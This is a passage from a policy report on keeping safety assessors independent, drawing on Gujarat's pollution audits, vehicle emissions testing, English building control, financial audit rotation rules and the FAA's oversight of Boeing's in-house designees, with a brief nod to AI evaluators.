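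Neither organisation lists the accuracy bonus among the parts the board adopted, but the board may have a rough substitute. ATIRA, a textile research body that audits some of the state's largest polluters, says the board decides how many clients each auditor gets, based partly on the auditor's quality and integrity. An auditor's future business then depends on the regulator's opinion, as it should. But ATIRA also designs effluent treatment plants and sells monitoring services to industry. An auditor that sells such services still has reasons to want a factory's goodwill, no matter how it got the audit.

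A later review found gaps and errors in the audits. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution. Only six reports estimated the unit's total air pollution, and five of those contained errors because the auditors had not converted some readings into the right measurement units. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the reports.

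Readings taken on different days can differ without anyone falsifying them, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. Many of the 26 units were also large power stations, refineries and cement works, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. But the errors do suggest that the board was not reading the reports closely. Gujarat had fixed the auditors' incentives, but in 2018 it abolished 223 of the board's posts while the board's workload was growing, which left too few people to use the audits.

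India's national government took up the idea in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. The rules require a random method for assigning auditors to projects, and bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project or auditing their own work. Yet one rule allows auditors to carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. The rules also give auditors a right to enter premises and take samples when a government body assigns the audit, but not when the company does.

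The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) criticises them for not dealing with the conflict of interest that payment creates. In the same article, Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at the policy institute Vidhi Legal, warned that the agency supervising the auditors could become pliant if it was not independent. In March 2026 the government made the National Productivity Council, which belongs to the department that promotes industry, the supervising agency. According to the council's website, application forms for auditors will be available soon, so the national scheme has no results yet.

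### Vehicle emissions tests

Exhaust tests for cars offer evidence on a much larger scale. In many places the owner chooses a private garage to do the test, and a garage that fails the car may lose the customer. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and manipulation by experts* and found that 27 US states licensed several private firms to do inspections and 11 ran them themselves.

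In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million car tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. In the formula, competition raises V because an owner with several garages to choose from can easily punish an honest one by going elsewhere.

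Bennett and colleagues expect competition to produce more leniency where rules restrict competition on price, since a garage that cannot offer a cheaper test can still attract customers with an easier one. A regulator who fixed assessors' fees but let companies choose their assessor might therefore make assessors more lenient. In Gujarat the fixed fee came with random assignment, so assessors could not win business by being lenient.

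Pierce and Snyder describe how a garage can help a car pass. The inspector may test a borderline car repeatedly until it gets under the limit, which can look like ordinary care. Outright fraud includes testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting exhaust from the equipment. The number of results dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as it did in the auditors' readings in Gujarat. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars so quickly.

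Chile offers a cleaner comparison because its government controls which firms may enter each local vehicle inspection market. Of more than 50 markets, about half had one firm, a quarter had two, and the rest had three or more. Barahona, Montero and Skorin found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* that misreporting appeared as soon as a second firm entered a market. Giving each market to one firm lowered approval rates and produced lasting cuts in emissions, without worse service. Firms can still compete for the right to serve a market under this arrangement, but drivers can't choose among them to find one that will pass their car.

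Awarding one firm the contract for each place is a simpler alternative to random assignment, but the regulator comes to rely on that firm and may be reluctant to dismiss it. The arrangement also works only if the regulator chooses firms for their accuracy, since a firm that wins by bidding low has to save money somewhere.

None of these studies assigned cars to garages at random, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial. But they cover far more assessments, in ordinary conditions, and their results are consistent with the trial's. They probably describe an extreme case, because a driver gains nothing from learning that a car pollutes other people's air but would want to know about failing brakes. Still, regulators mostly require assessment when the danger is to other people, which is when clients have less use for an honest assessor.

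### Building inspectors in England

A developer who sells a block of flats and moves on is in much the same position as the driver of the polluting car. From the mid-1980s, developers in England could choose either the local council's building control department or a private firm, known as an approved inspector, to check that their work met the building regulations. Councils had to compete with these firms for the work and the fees.

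In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that approved inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to protect the public. It was especially critical of the National House Building Council, a large provider of private building control, which it found had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely the industry was using combustible insulation on tall buildings. An inspector who spoke up would have annoyed clients across the industry and could have lost more business than by failing one building at inspection.

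The Grenfell Tower fire shows that public inspection can fail too. The council's own building control department had inspected the refurbishment, and the Inquiry concluded that the department bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. Public employment would protect inspectors from losing clients if councils did not have to compete for the work, but inspectors would still need the time and knowledge to recognise a dangerous wall.

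The Inquiry asked the government to appoint an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest in the process should perform building control. It did not recommend abolishing private inspection outright. The government accepted the request in February 2025 and appointed a panel under Judith Hackitt, the engineer who had reviewed the building regulations after the fire. Parliament had already stopped developers of higher-risk buildings from choosing their inspectors, but developers of lower buildings could still choose theirs.

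An intermediate option is to keep private inspectors but have a public body assign them. The Inquiry's evidence about the conflict of interest is detailed and persuasive, but it came from documents and witnesses. Nobody reinspected a random sample of buildings to compare the inspectors whom clients had chosen with the rest. The evidence therefore gives a good account of how the pressure worked in England, but no figure comparable to Gujarat's 29 percent.

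### Rules on rotation and cooling-off

When the client still chooses the assessor, rotation at least limits how long the two work together. Most experience with rotation comes from financial auditing. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules then bar them from returning for another five. The audit firm can remain indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, which Congress did not adopt.

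The European Union also requires companies to change audit firms. Under a 2014 regulation, a firm may audit a bank, an insurer or a listed company for up to ten years, and then may not audit it again for four. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. The leading partners must still change within seven years.

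The American rule removes one person's attachment to the client but doesn't change the firm's income from that client. A new partner who loses a large client in the first year will have to explain the loss to colleagues, so nearly as much business is at stake as before. The European rule reduces the amount at stake, but slowly. In the second year of a ten-year appointment, the firm still has eight years of fees to protect.

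Cooling-off periods apply when auditors take jobs with their clients. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. In the EU, a leading audit partner must wait one year before taking a senior post at a client, or two if the client is a listed company, a bank or an insurer. One worry is that an auditor who hopes for such a job will be lenient with the client. Another is that a former auditor will know the audit firm's methods and be friends with the people now auditing the company.

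Research on these moves is divided. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director made larger unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) did not find a consistent link between hiring from the auditor and worse accounts. A cooling-off period places little burden on the regulator, but it requires the assessor's staff to give up a career option, and too long a period could discourage good people from becoming assessors.

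### Familiarity and knowledge of the client

Some of the best evidence that auditors are more lenient with factories they know comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at global brands' suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. They also recorded fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

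A factory might have fewer violations on a later visit because it had corrected the earlier ones. The study did not assign auditors at random, so it cannot fully rule out such explanations. But improvement alone would not explain why the results depended on whether the same auditor returned. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may look where the problems were last time and miss new ones.

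Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found a benefit from rotation in China, where partners had to leave a client after five years. They measured how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from someone new to the accounts. They were also more frequent in the old partner's last year, presumably because that partner knew a successor was about to go through the files. If so, rotation works partly as a backcheck, making it more likely that problems the departing assessor let pass will be detected.

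Other studies of financial audits found that the risk of fraud is highest in an auditor's early years with a company. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared American companies that had committed accounting fraud with similar companies that had not. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's appointment, and saw no sign that it became more likely after a long appointment. A new auditor does not yet know which numbers are unusual for the company. However, these companies had mostly changed auditors by choice, and a company has a reason to change if it is planning a fraud or has just fallen out with a strict auditor. The link between new auditors and fraud may therefore partly reflect which companies change auditors.

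Italy avoids some of that problem because it has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that incoming firms put in extra hours in the first year, but the quality of accounts was still lower in the first three years than later. When GAO studied the question for Congress in 2003, the large American audit firms expected their first-year audit costs to rise by more than 20 percent if rotation became compulsory. Those firms had an interest in keeping their clients, so their forecast deserves some suspicion, but the Italian results suggest they were right that learning a client takes time.

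Gujarat's experience is another reason for caution about relying on rotation. Before the experiment began, audit firms were already limited to three years in a row at the same plant, yet false reports were common. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another, so the limit did not make leniency less valuable. The experiment's new rules worked without changing the three-year limit.

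How often assessors should rotate depends on how long they need to learn the system they assess. A technician who measures smoke from a standard boiler loses little by moving to another factory each year. An assessor who needs a year to understand a flight-control system will have only four useful years in a five-year term, and the company's engineers will know more than the assessor for much of that time. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for financial audits. Rotation also requires enough competent firms. Four firms dominate the audits of large companies, and one of them may be disqualified because it already sells the client consulting services. The shortage is likely to be worse for AI evaluators.

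Replacing the person who signs the report while keeping the same firm is a reasonable compromise when knowledge of the client is hard to acquire. The files and junior staff stay, and the new signatory has fewer friendships with the client's staff to protect. Staggering the changes so that the whole team never leaves at once makes this safer.

Much of the conflict between preventing familiarity and letting assessors gain knowledge arises because the company chooses its assessor. If a regulator appoints the assessor for, say, six years, and the company can neither end the appointment early nor renew it, the assessor has time to learn the product and no contract to win by being lenient. Some friendliness will still develop, which backchecks can partly correct. Where the company chooses, the regulator has to use short terms to limit the damage, so assessors learn less about the product.

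## Separating in-house designees from line management

A regulator can appoint an outside assessor and pay the fee from a common fund. It has fewer options with an in-house designee, who works for the assessed company and usually hopes to stay there, but it can limit managers' power over the designee.

### What managers control

A manager who wants an approval rarely has to threaten anyone, because an engineer who has held up a programme already knows how much power managers have. Managers choose who becomes a designee, decide raises, hand out assignments, set deadlines, rank staff for layoffs and write the yearly reviews that promotions depend on.

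A regulator or company can change who exercises each of these powers, or on what terms, instead of asking the manager to behave well.

| Manager's power | Structural answer | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the designee | The regulator approves each person | The FAA, since 2022, for companies that design aircraft or their equipment |
| Pay | Someone outside the design programme decides raises | Boeing, only in part, since 2021 |
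| Ranking for layoffs | Someone outside the design programme does the ranking | Boeing, only in part, since 2021 |
| Assignments | A ban on duties that conflict with the delegated work | The FAA, for every ODA unit |
| Deadlines | The assessor reports to a manager who can put safety before cost and schedule | Operators of US nuclear plants |
| Performance review | Another qualified designee judges the delegated work | The FAA, in guidance published in 2026 |

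The FAA's expert panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4 percent of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. Safety made up a third of an operational score weighted at 15 percent, so it contributed 5 points to a final score of 116. That formula gives a senior executive little financial reason to protect an engineer who delays a delivery.

### The unit and its members

The FAA's basic rules for these units, *Organization Designation Authorization* (eCFR, 2005), require at least one qualified administrator to run the unit and enough expert staff to make the findings. Before the unit starts work, the FAA must approve a procedures manual that describes the unit's place in the company, each position in the unit and how the company appoints people. If a change in staff or structure may affect the unit's ability to perform a function, no member may perform that function until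 the FAA approves the change.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (FAA, 2026) gives guidance for a new kind of ODA unit that certifies pilots and mechanics. It requires the unit's administrator to be a full-time employee with enough standing in the company to act on the FAA's behalf. The administrator may hold a second post, such as training manager, if the two jobs do not conflict and the company's manual and organisation chart show both. Each unit member must also have enough time for the delegated work, so an overloaded designee has at least a formal ground for complaint.

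In 2020, Congress gave the FAA control over appointments. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, anyone selected since January 2022 needs the FAA's approval to join the unit of a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or equipment. The company nominates someone from its own staff, a contractor or a supplier's employee, and the FAA has 30 days to decide. The FAA considers the nominee's technical skill, knowledge of the rules and any recent serious enforcement action. It also requires good moral character, as it already does for airline pilots. The FAA cannot delegate the decision to the company, and it may withdraw its approval at any time.

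A nominee can sometimes start work during those 30 days, if the FAA is satisfied with the company's safeguards. If the FAA then rejects the nominee, it must review every decision that person made in the meantime.

This procedure is better at keeping out unqualified people than compliant ones. An agreeable engineer with good qualifications will pass every test on the list, and the FAA can't propose someone tougher. A company needs the FAA's approval to add a member, but this section sets no conditions on removing one. The separate ban on reprisals covers some removals, but only if someone can show why the company dropped the engineer.

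The FAA checks appointments less closely outside aircraft design. For the units that certify pilots and mechanics, it expects to stop reviewing new members after two years unless problems have appeared or the company has made too few appointments for the FAA to judge.

The FAA addresses the power over assignments by requiring a company to ensure that a unit member's other duties do not affect the delegated work. *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (FAA, 2024) explains that conflicting duties count as interference whatever the company intended. An engineer responsible for getting a part approved by a certain date should therefore not make the finding on that part. But unit members may still have ordinary jobs, so avoiding many conflicts depends on how carefully someone divides the work.

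### Nuclear plants and European aircraft

The United States has required a similar separation at nuclear plants since 1970, in a quality assurance rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now enforces. People who check quality must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", but the rule does not prescribe an organisation chart. It also requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, though that person may work for the same company.

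This rule deals with deadlines more directly than the FAA's does, because it names cost and schedule as pressures that checkers need protection from. Its weakness is that the company has a lot of room to interpret "sufficient". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor. In its own investigation, the operator blamed a focus on production. The plant's quality assurance department had the required independence on paper, but it had not stopped the reactor from running.

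In Europe, a company approved to design aircraft must have compliance verification engineers independently check its evidence of compliance before it submits that evidence to EASA, the European regulator. Under EASA's guidance, these engineers may not check data they created, but they can work alongside the people whose data they check. The company chooses them, and they may have the same boss as the designers.

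The European rule therefore protects against people checking their own work, but does much less about pay or promotion. This is reasonable if the regulator examines the results closely, as EASA's engineers do when they review the technical basis of selected decisions. A European checker also vouches for the company's claim, whereas an ODA unit member makes a finding for the government. The FAA relies more on its designees' independence, so it has more reason to care who controls their careers.

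### Pressure on Boeing's designees

In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its in-house designees about pressure. More than 520 took part, and 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent had experienced it more than once. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* includes the results, which a whistleblower gave to Congress.

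Respondents named heavy workload and tight schedules among the causes of the pressure. They also described confusion between their roles as the FAA's representative and as Boeing's own subject expert. A ban on threats would not address any of these problems. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That is some evidence that Boeing's training worked, but an engineer can know how to report pressure and still be under it.

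At least one unit member had noticed a serious fault in the MAX. In December 2015, this engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, the engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had discussed the possibility and decided crews could manage it. In the committee's account, colleagues dismissed a warning, which is a different problem from threatening someone's career. A separate supervisor would have helped only by pursuing the question further.

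Complaints of pressure continued after the crashes. Gates gives the results of three later surveys in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*. Shepardson reported that in August 2020, between the first and second surveys, the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine for undue pressure on Boeing's designees.

| Year | Who ran the survey | What respondents reported | Share |
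|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Undue pressure | 39% |
| 2019 | Boeing | Undue pressure | 44% |
| 2021 | The FAA, with a sample of unit employees | Concerns and experiences suggesting that the environment did not support their independence | 35% |
| 2022 | An outside firm hired by Boeing | Interference from management | Just under 14% |

Boeing reorganised between the last two surveys. It separated the designees' unit from the design engineers in 2021, and the unit now sits in a safety office whose head reports to the chief engineer. The company's other engineers have also reported up to the chief engineer since a reform announced in 2019. Designees and designers therefore still share a boss, but only at the top of the engineering organisation.

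The fall to 14 percent is hard to interpret because the surveys covered different things. Boeing's managers were also under much closer public scrutiny by 2022, so the new structure doesn't account for all of the improvement. When asked in 2022 for a direct comparison, 49 percent of the engineers said interference had eased, 45 percent saw no change and 6 percent thought it had become worse. Those answers are probably the better measure of progress, and they suggest a more modest improvement.

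Eugene Soltes, the Harvard Business School professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that those who perceived interference mostly gave examples from the past, so the 14 percent may overstate how much interference was still happening. But Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1 percent of respondents had some concern about retaliation. Soltes said that about 20 percent of employees at large multinational companies typically report such a fear. That comparison is not very reassuring, because most of those employees do not certify aircraft for a government.

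### The expert panel's evidence

Boeing commissioned the 2022 survey itself. The expert panel that Congress ordered drew on broader evidence. According to *Oral Statement* (Meshkati, 2024), its 24 members worked for almost a year. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, sorting the answers into positive and negative. Over 11 weeks they also held more than 250 interviews, of at least an hour each, with Boeing and FAA employees. Those at Boeing ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

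Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said its legal department had briefed them beforehand. This may have made people more guarded, so the criticism they still offered deserves some weight. The panel did not publish how many people described each problem, so it is hard to tell how common any of them was. De Luis told senators that no panel member dissented. The members included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification work, which makes the panel's criticism of the FAA more credible.

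The panel found that Boeing had not put some of the separation into practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. None of the written procedures that the panel reviewed explained how work got done under the new structure. They still referred to the previous one, so an engineer who followed them would have gone back to the old chain of command.

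Performance reviews were another weak point. Boeing must audit each engineering unit member's delegated work every year, and it included people from outside the unit in those audits, among them the engineer's company supervisor, who also had authority over the engineer's pay and career. The supervisor could mark an engineer down for poor delegated work when the real reason was an unwelcome finding. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the unit from the audit. According to de Luis, employees who insisted on a safety concern might fare worse in the next round of raises.

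Because Boeing supplied no measurements of its reforms, the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them. Boeing could fairly easily compare the raises and layoff rankings of unit members who had recently refused a finding with those of similar engineers who had not, and count how many of those who refused were later moved to other work without asking to be. Refusals may be rare, so one year's figures would prove little, but a pattern over several years would be hard to dismiss.

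The loss of experienced staff also affects independence. Boeing had introduced incentive pay to attract and keep unit members, but people told the panel that its retention efforts were neither effective nor timely. According to Gates, the FAA had already complained in 2021 that Boeing was appointing younger engineers without the necessary expertise. A newcomer who is unsure of the technical answer will find it harder to resist a confident manager, even if someone else writes the newcomer's review. Incentive pay can help keep experienced members, but Boeing would need to keep any bonus independent of how many approvals they give.

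Protecting designees from Boeing's managers achieves little if those managers can appeal to the FAA to overrule them. This happened when FAA managers sided with Boeing against unit members and the agency's own oversight team. Shepardson's 2020 article quotes an FAA employee who compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a dispute. They could still overrule the team, but only after hearing its reasons. Requiring them to record why they disagreed would strengthen the protection.

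### Changes since 2024

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (FAA, 2024), it said that 44 were for Boeing, seven for itself and two for both. It also said it was tracking the completion of each, but gave no dates.

The FAA's clearest step since then was to issue a new version of its ODA order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (FAA, 2025), on 1 October 2025. Previously, the FAA had set out its detailed policy on interference in a series of notices that each expired after a year. According to *Questions and Answers* (FAA, 2025), the new order includes the ban on interference and strengthens the approval of unit members. Companies have 12 months from the order's effective date to submit revised manuals, and the FAA's oversight teams have 15 months to approve them. If a team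 cannot approve a manual in time, it must start the process of suspending the company's authority.

If the order took effect on the day the FAA issued it, the deadline for manuals passed in October 2026 and the deadline for approvals falls in January 2027. It's too early to tell whether the manuals will change daily practice. Boeing's experience with its last reorganisation is a reason to ask unit members who their boss is as well as read the manual.

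The FAA may also have partly addressed the problem of performance reviews. Its 2026 guidance requires anyone who audits a unit member's performance of a delegated function to hold the same authority. The guidance is for units that certify pilots and mechanics, but it cites a general chapter of the order. If the FAA applies the requirement to Boeing's engineers, a line manager without that authority could no longer grade their delegated work but could still decide their raises.

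The FAA's decision in July 2026 to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again gives little evidence about whether Boeing's in-house designees are separate from line management. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, describes the review behind that decision as one of production and quality systems. We may learn more from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* on the German news site airliners.de.

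### Keeping designees close to the design

Separation can cut designees off from the work they have to judge. Some of Boeing's engineering unit members outside Washington state told the panel that they felt isolated and had little organised mentoring or knowledge sharing. Colleagues who feared being accused of interference could avoid the risk by saying nothing to unit members. In some parts of the company, people could not talk openly with unit members while a design was still taking shape, which the panel thought might be hampering the engineering.

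The engineer who asked about the MCAS sensor shows what could be lost through such silence. The engineer was following the design as it developed and raised the question 15 months before the FAA certified the MAX, when a change would still have been fairly cheap. A designee who saw only the finished file might never have thought to ask.

A designee can attend the same meetings as the designers and still be independent of their manager if someone else decides the designee's raises, layoff ranking and performance reviews. This would remove most of the manager's power over the designee while preserving most of the designee's knowledge. Boeing seems to have ended up with partly the opposite, since colleagues kept their distance from designees and pay could still be used to retaliate against them.

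Confusion about the rules probably made the silence worse. The U.S. Code defines interference by behaviour as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence a unit member improperly. Arguing about whether a test proves compliance is much milder than that. The FAA's 2024 notice is broader, covering acts intended "to influence or prejudice" the member's work, and it leaves out the word "improperly". Anyone who argues a technical point with a unit member intends to influence the result, so a cautious engineer could easily read the notice as a reason to keep quiet. The FAA could fix this with little effort by publishing examples of arguments that are allowed.

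The panel heard that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. This gave colleagues another reason to be wary of unit members, who might have to pass on whatever they were told. The panel told the FAA not to pressure unit members for such information, which seems right, provided that members remain free to volunteer it.

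It is harder to decide how much a designee should help. The panel thought that unit members could mentor colleagues and help them develop the case for compliance without undue influence. Yet an engineer who has helped write the case is badly placed to find fault with it, even without any pressure. The nuclear and European rules both require a different person to do the check. Boeing could do the same by having one unit member advise the designers and another make the finding. That would take two experienced people for each item when such people are leaving. Where Boeing can't supply both, the FAA could make the finding itself, if it has an engineer available.

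## Protecting assessors who report and giving them a direct channel

Designees face less pressure when design managers don't control their pay and reviews, but some managers will still try to pressure them. US law therefore forbids interference with unit members and lets them take a problem straight to the FAA. The complaint procedure is less direct because the company that employs both the designee and the manager investigates first.

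### What the law forbids

Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a supervisor who interferes with a unit member's delegated work can be fined personally. Interference covers threats, harassment and conflicting duties. The fine applies only to supervisors at companies that build transport-category airplanes, such as Boeing, so it excludes supervisors at engine makers and Boeing employees who supervise nobody. The FAA can still penalise their companies, because an older regulation requires every ODA holder to protect its unit from interference.

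In September 2022 an FAA notice extended the new complaint procedures to every company with an ODA. About 140 authorizations existed at the time, more than half of them for modifying aircraft or making parts, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*.

The statute's definition of interference does not mention reprisals. A manager who gives a designee a poor review after an unwelcome finding has not made a threat, and a quiet refusal to promote someone is hardly "blatant or egregious". The FAA addressed this in its 2024 notice, which treats reprisal as interference and gives examples such as changes to a member's employment status, pay, duties, work location or retention. The notice also protects a member who has only considered making a report.

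The FAA had proposed to fine Boeing for such conduct a few months before Congress passed the ban. Anchorage Daily News (2020) reported that the agency accused at least four senior managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant, including the vice president of 787 operations, of pressuring the people who checked the aircraft. One allegation, described in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020), was that Boeing declined even to interview a "highly qualified" unit manager who had reported undue pressure and later sought a promotion. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $1.21 million to settle this case and another about an inspection. Its revenue that year was about $62 billion, so the fine itself was unlikely to change Boeing's behavior.

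In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one of them, an employee pressed a member of Boeing's ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The total also covers hundreds of quality violations, so we can infer little from it about the size of the fine for interference. The FAA described the person who applied the pressure only as an employee from outside the ODA unit, and proposed to fine the company. It did so more than 18 months after the end of the period it investigated.

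### How a complaint proceeds

The 2024 notice requires each company to survey its unit members anonymously once a year about whether they have experienced or know of any unreported interference. Members can also complain to the company or the FAA at any time, and colleagues who witness pressure must have a way to report it. The company has two business days to tell its FAA oversight team about any complaint. One of the ODA unit's administrators then leads the investigation.

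| Step | Who does it | Days allowed | Days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the complaint | Company | 30 | 30 |
| Send the results to the FAA | Company | 15 | 45 |
| Review the results and propose a response | FAA oversight team | 30 | 75 |
| Review the proposed response | FAA Interference Review Team | 30 | 105 |
| Give the company the FAA's decision | FAA oversight team | 15 | 120 |

The first report to the FAA falls within the 30 days for the investigation, so it adds nothing to the total of 30 + 15 + 30 + 30 + 15 = 120 days. The process can take longer because the oversight team can give the company an extension, and if the FAA rejects the company's conclusion, it can ask for a meeting within another 15 days. The company must draw up a schedule for any corrective action, but the notice sets no time limit for that action.

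During the investigation, the designee may still be working for the manager named in the complaint. The ban on reprisals still applies, but the notice does not postpone performance reviews or layoff rankings. The FAA sends its decision to the company, and the notice does not require anyone to tell the designee the result.

The FAA could bar companies from changing a complainant's pay, duties or layoff ranking during those 120 days unless the oversight team agrees. Some employees who expected a bad review might then complain to delay it. But a four-month delay would do a company little harm, whereas a designee who loses a job in the second month may never get it back.

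### The company investigates itself

The more serious weakness is that the company investigates first. Even if a designee complains directly to the FAA's oversight team, the FAA sends the complaint to the company and asks it to begin the 30-day investigation. The administrator in charge works for the company and may have to find against a much more senior colleague. A finding of interference also exposes the company to a fine or the loss of its ODA, so it has a strong reason to conclude that there was none.

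A dispute over two Boeing designees shows how hard it can be to challenge such a conclusion. SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, alleged that managers retaliated after the two insisted that Boeing re-examine engineering work on the 777 and 787 in light of a new FAA advisory. The engineers won the argument after nearly six months, with the FAA's backing, but then received poor performance reviews. The union said, as quoted by the television station KION, that their manager admitted giving the low ratings at the request of the managers who had to resubmit the work.

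One engineer left Boeing. The other complained through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system, and Boeing then had to report the complaint to the FAA, according to the union's statement (*SPEEA Alleges Retaliation in Boeing ODA Case*, copied on jotup.co). Boeing told Fortune (2024) that its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board to get the investigators' report, which it wanted so that it could appeal the engineer's review. Boeing told The Columbian that giving the report to anyone outside the FAA would depart from its standard practice.

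Both sides had an interest in how the public saw the case, and their statements do not settle who was right. But the engineer had to contest a career-damaging review without seeing the evidence that supposedly justified it. Boeing had good reason to protect its witnesses, but it could have done so by removing their names, and protecting them was a weaker justification for withholding the investigators' reasoning.

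In 2023, the FAA added an Interference Review Team to address the problem of companies investigating themselves. The team checks whether the facts support a company's finding of no interference. It can disagree with the oversight team, whose members deal with the company every week and may want to avoid conflict with it. The review team should catch reports whose evidence contradicts their conclusions. It is less likely to notice that a company never interviewed a witness, because its review starts from the evidence the company documented and the notice doesn't require anyone at the FAA to speak to the designee. The second review would be considerably stronger if the FAA spoke to the designee before accepting a finding of no interference.

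The yearly survey has also become less useful. Two earlier notices required a full investigation whenever anonymous answers suggested unreported interference. The FAA called that requirement an error and removed it in 2024. Investigators can do little with an answer that gives no name, date or place, but a company whose survey suggests widespread interference now only has to evaluate the data and show the results to its oversight team.

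### What replaced the notice

The FAA let the notice expire on 7 September 2025 and issued its revised ODA order 24 days later, on 1 October. The statute and the companies' own procedures manuals still applied in between. The draft order (FAA, 2024) had also included unit members' freedom to communicate with the agency.

It is less clear what happened to the Interference Review Team. The FAA's *Crosswalk*, a July 2025 guide to how the new order treats older policies, lists the notice as "partially incorporated" and still applicable to the team's work. The FAA had always intended to leave the team's role in the notice, but the notice lapsed two months later. The team was the main check on companies that clear themselves, so the FAA should state publicly whether the team still reviews every case and under what authority. The guide also doesn't show whether the order kept each of the notice's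 time limits.

The most recent addition, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026), requires companies to train unit members and administrators every year on the ban on interference and how to report violations. Anyone who misses the training must stop doing delegated work until they complete it. This should help newcomers, though nearly all the Boeing designees surveyed in 2016 already knew how to report pressure.

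### Speaking to the regulator without permission

The U.S. Code protects a unit member's conversations with FAA staff, even if the member only wants advice and isn't filing a complaint. The FAA's notice required companies to state this freedom in their procedures manuals. A company could recommend that members ask a colleague or an administrator first, but could not require it.

Companies could also set up a process for sharing what the FAA had told one member, so that all members received the same guidance. This is sensible for technical questions, but it would deter a member from asking about a manager's conduct if the answer circulated around the office in a way that made clear who had asked.

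The FAA must also assign expert advisers to the unit members who make compliance findings at the makers of large airliners and their engines. Its 2021 policy covered engineering and flight-test members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. Advisers talk regularly with their assigned members and monitor whether the members' work follows FAA policy.

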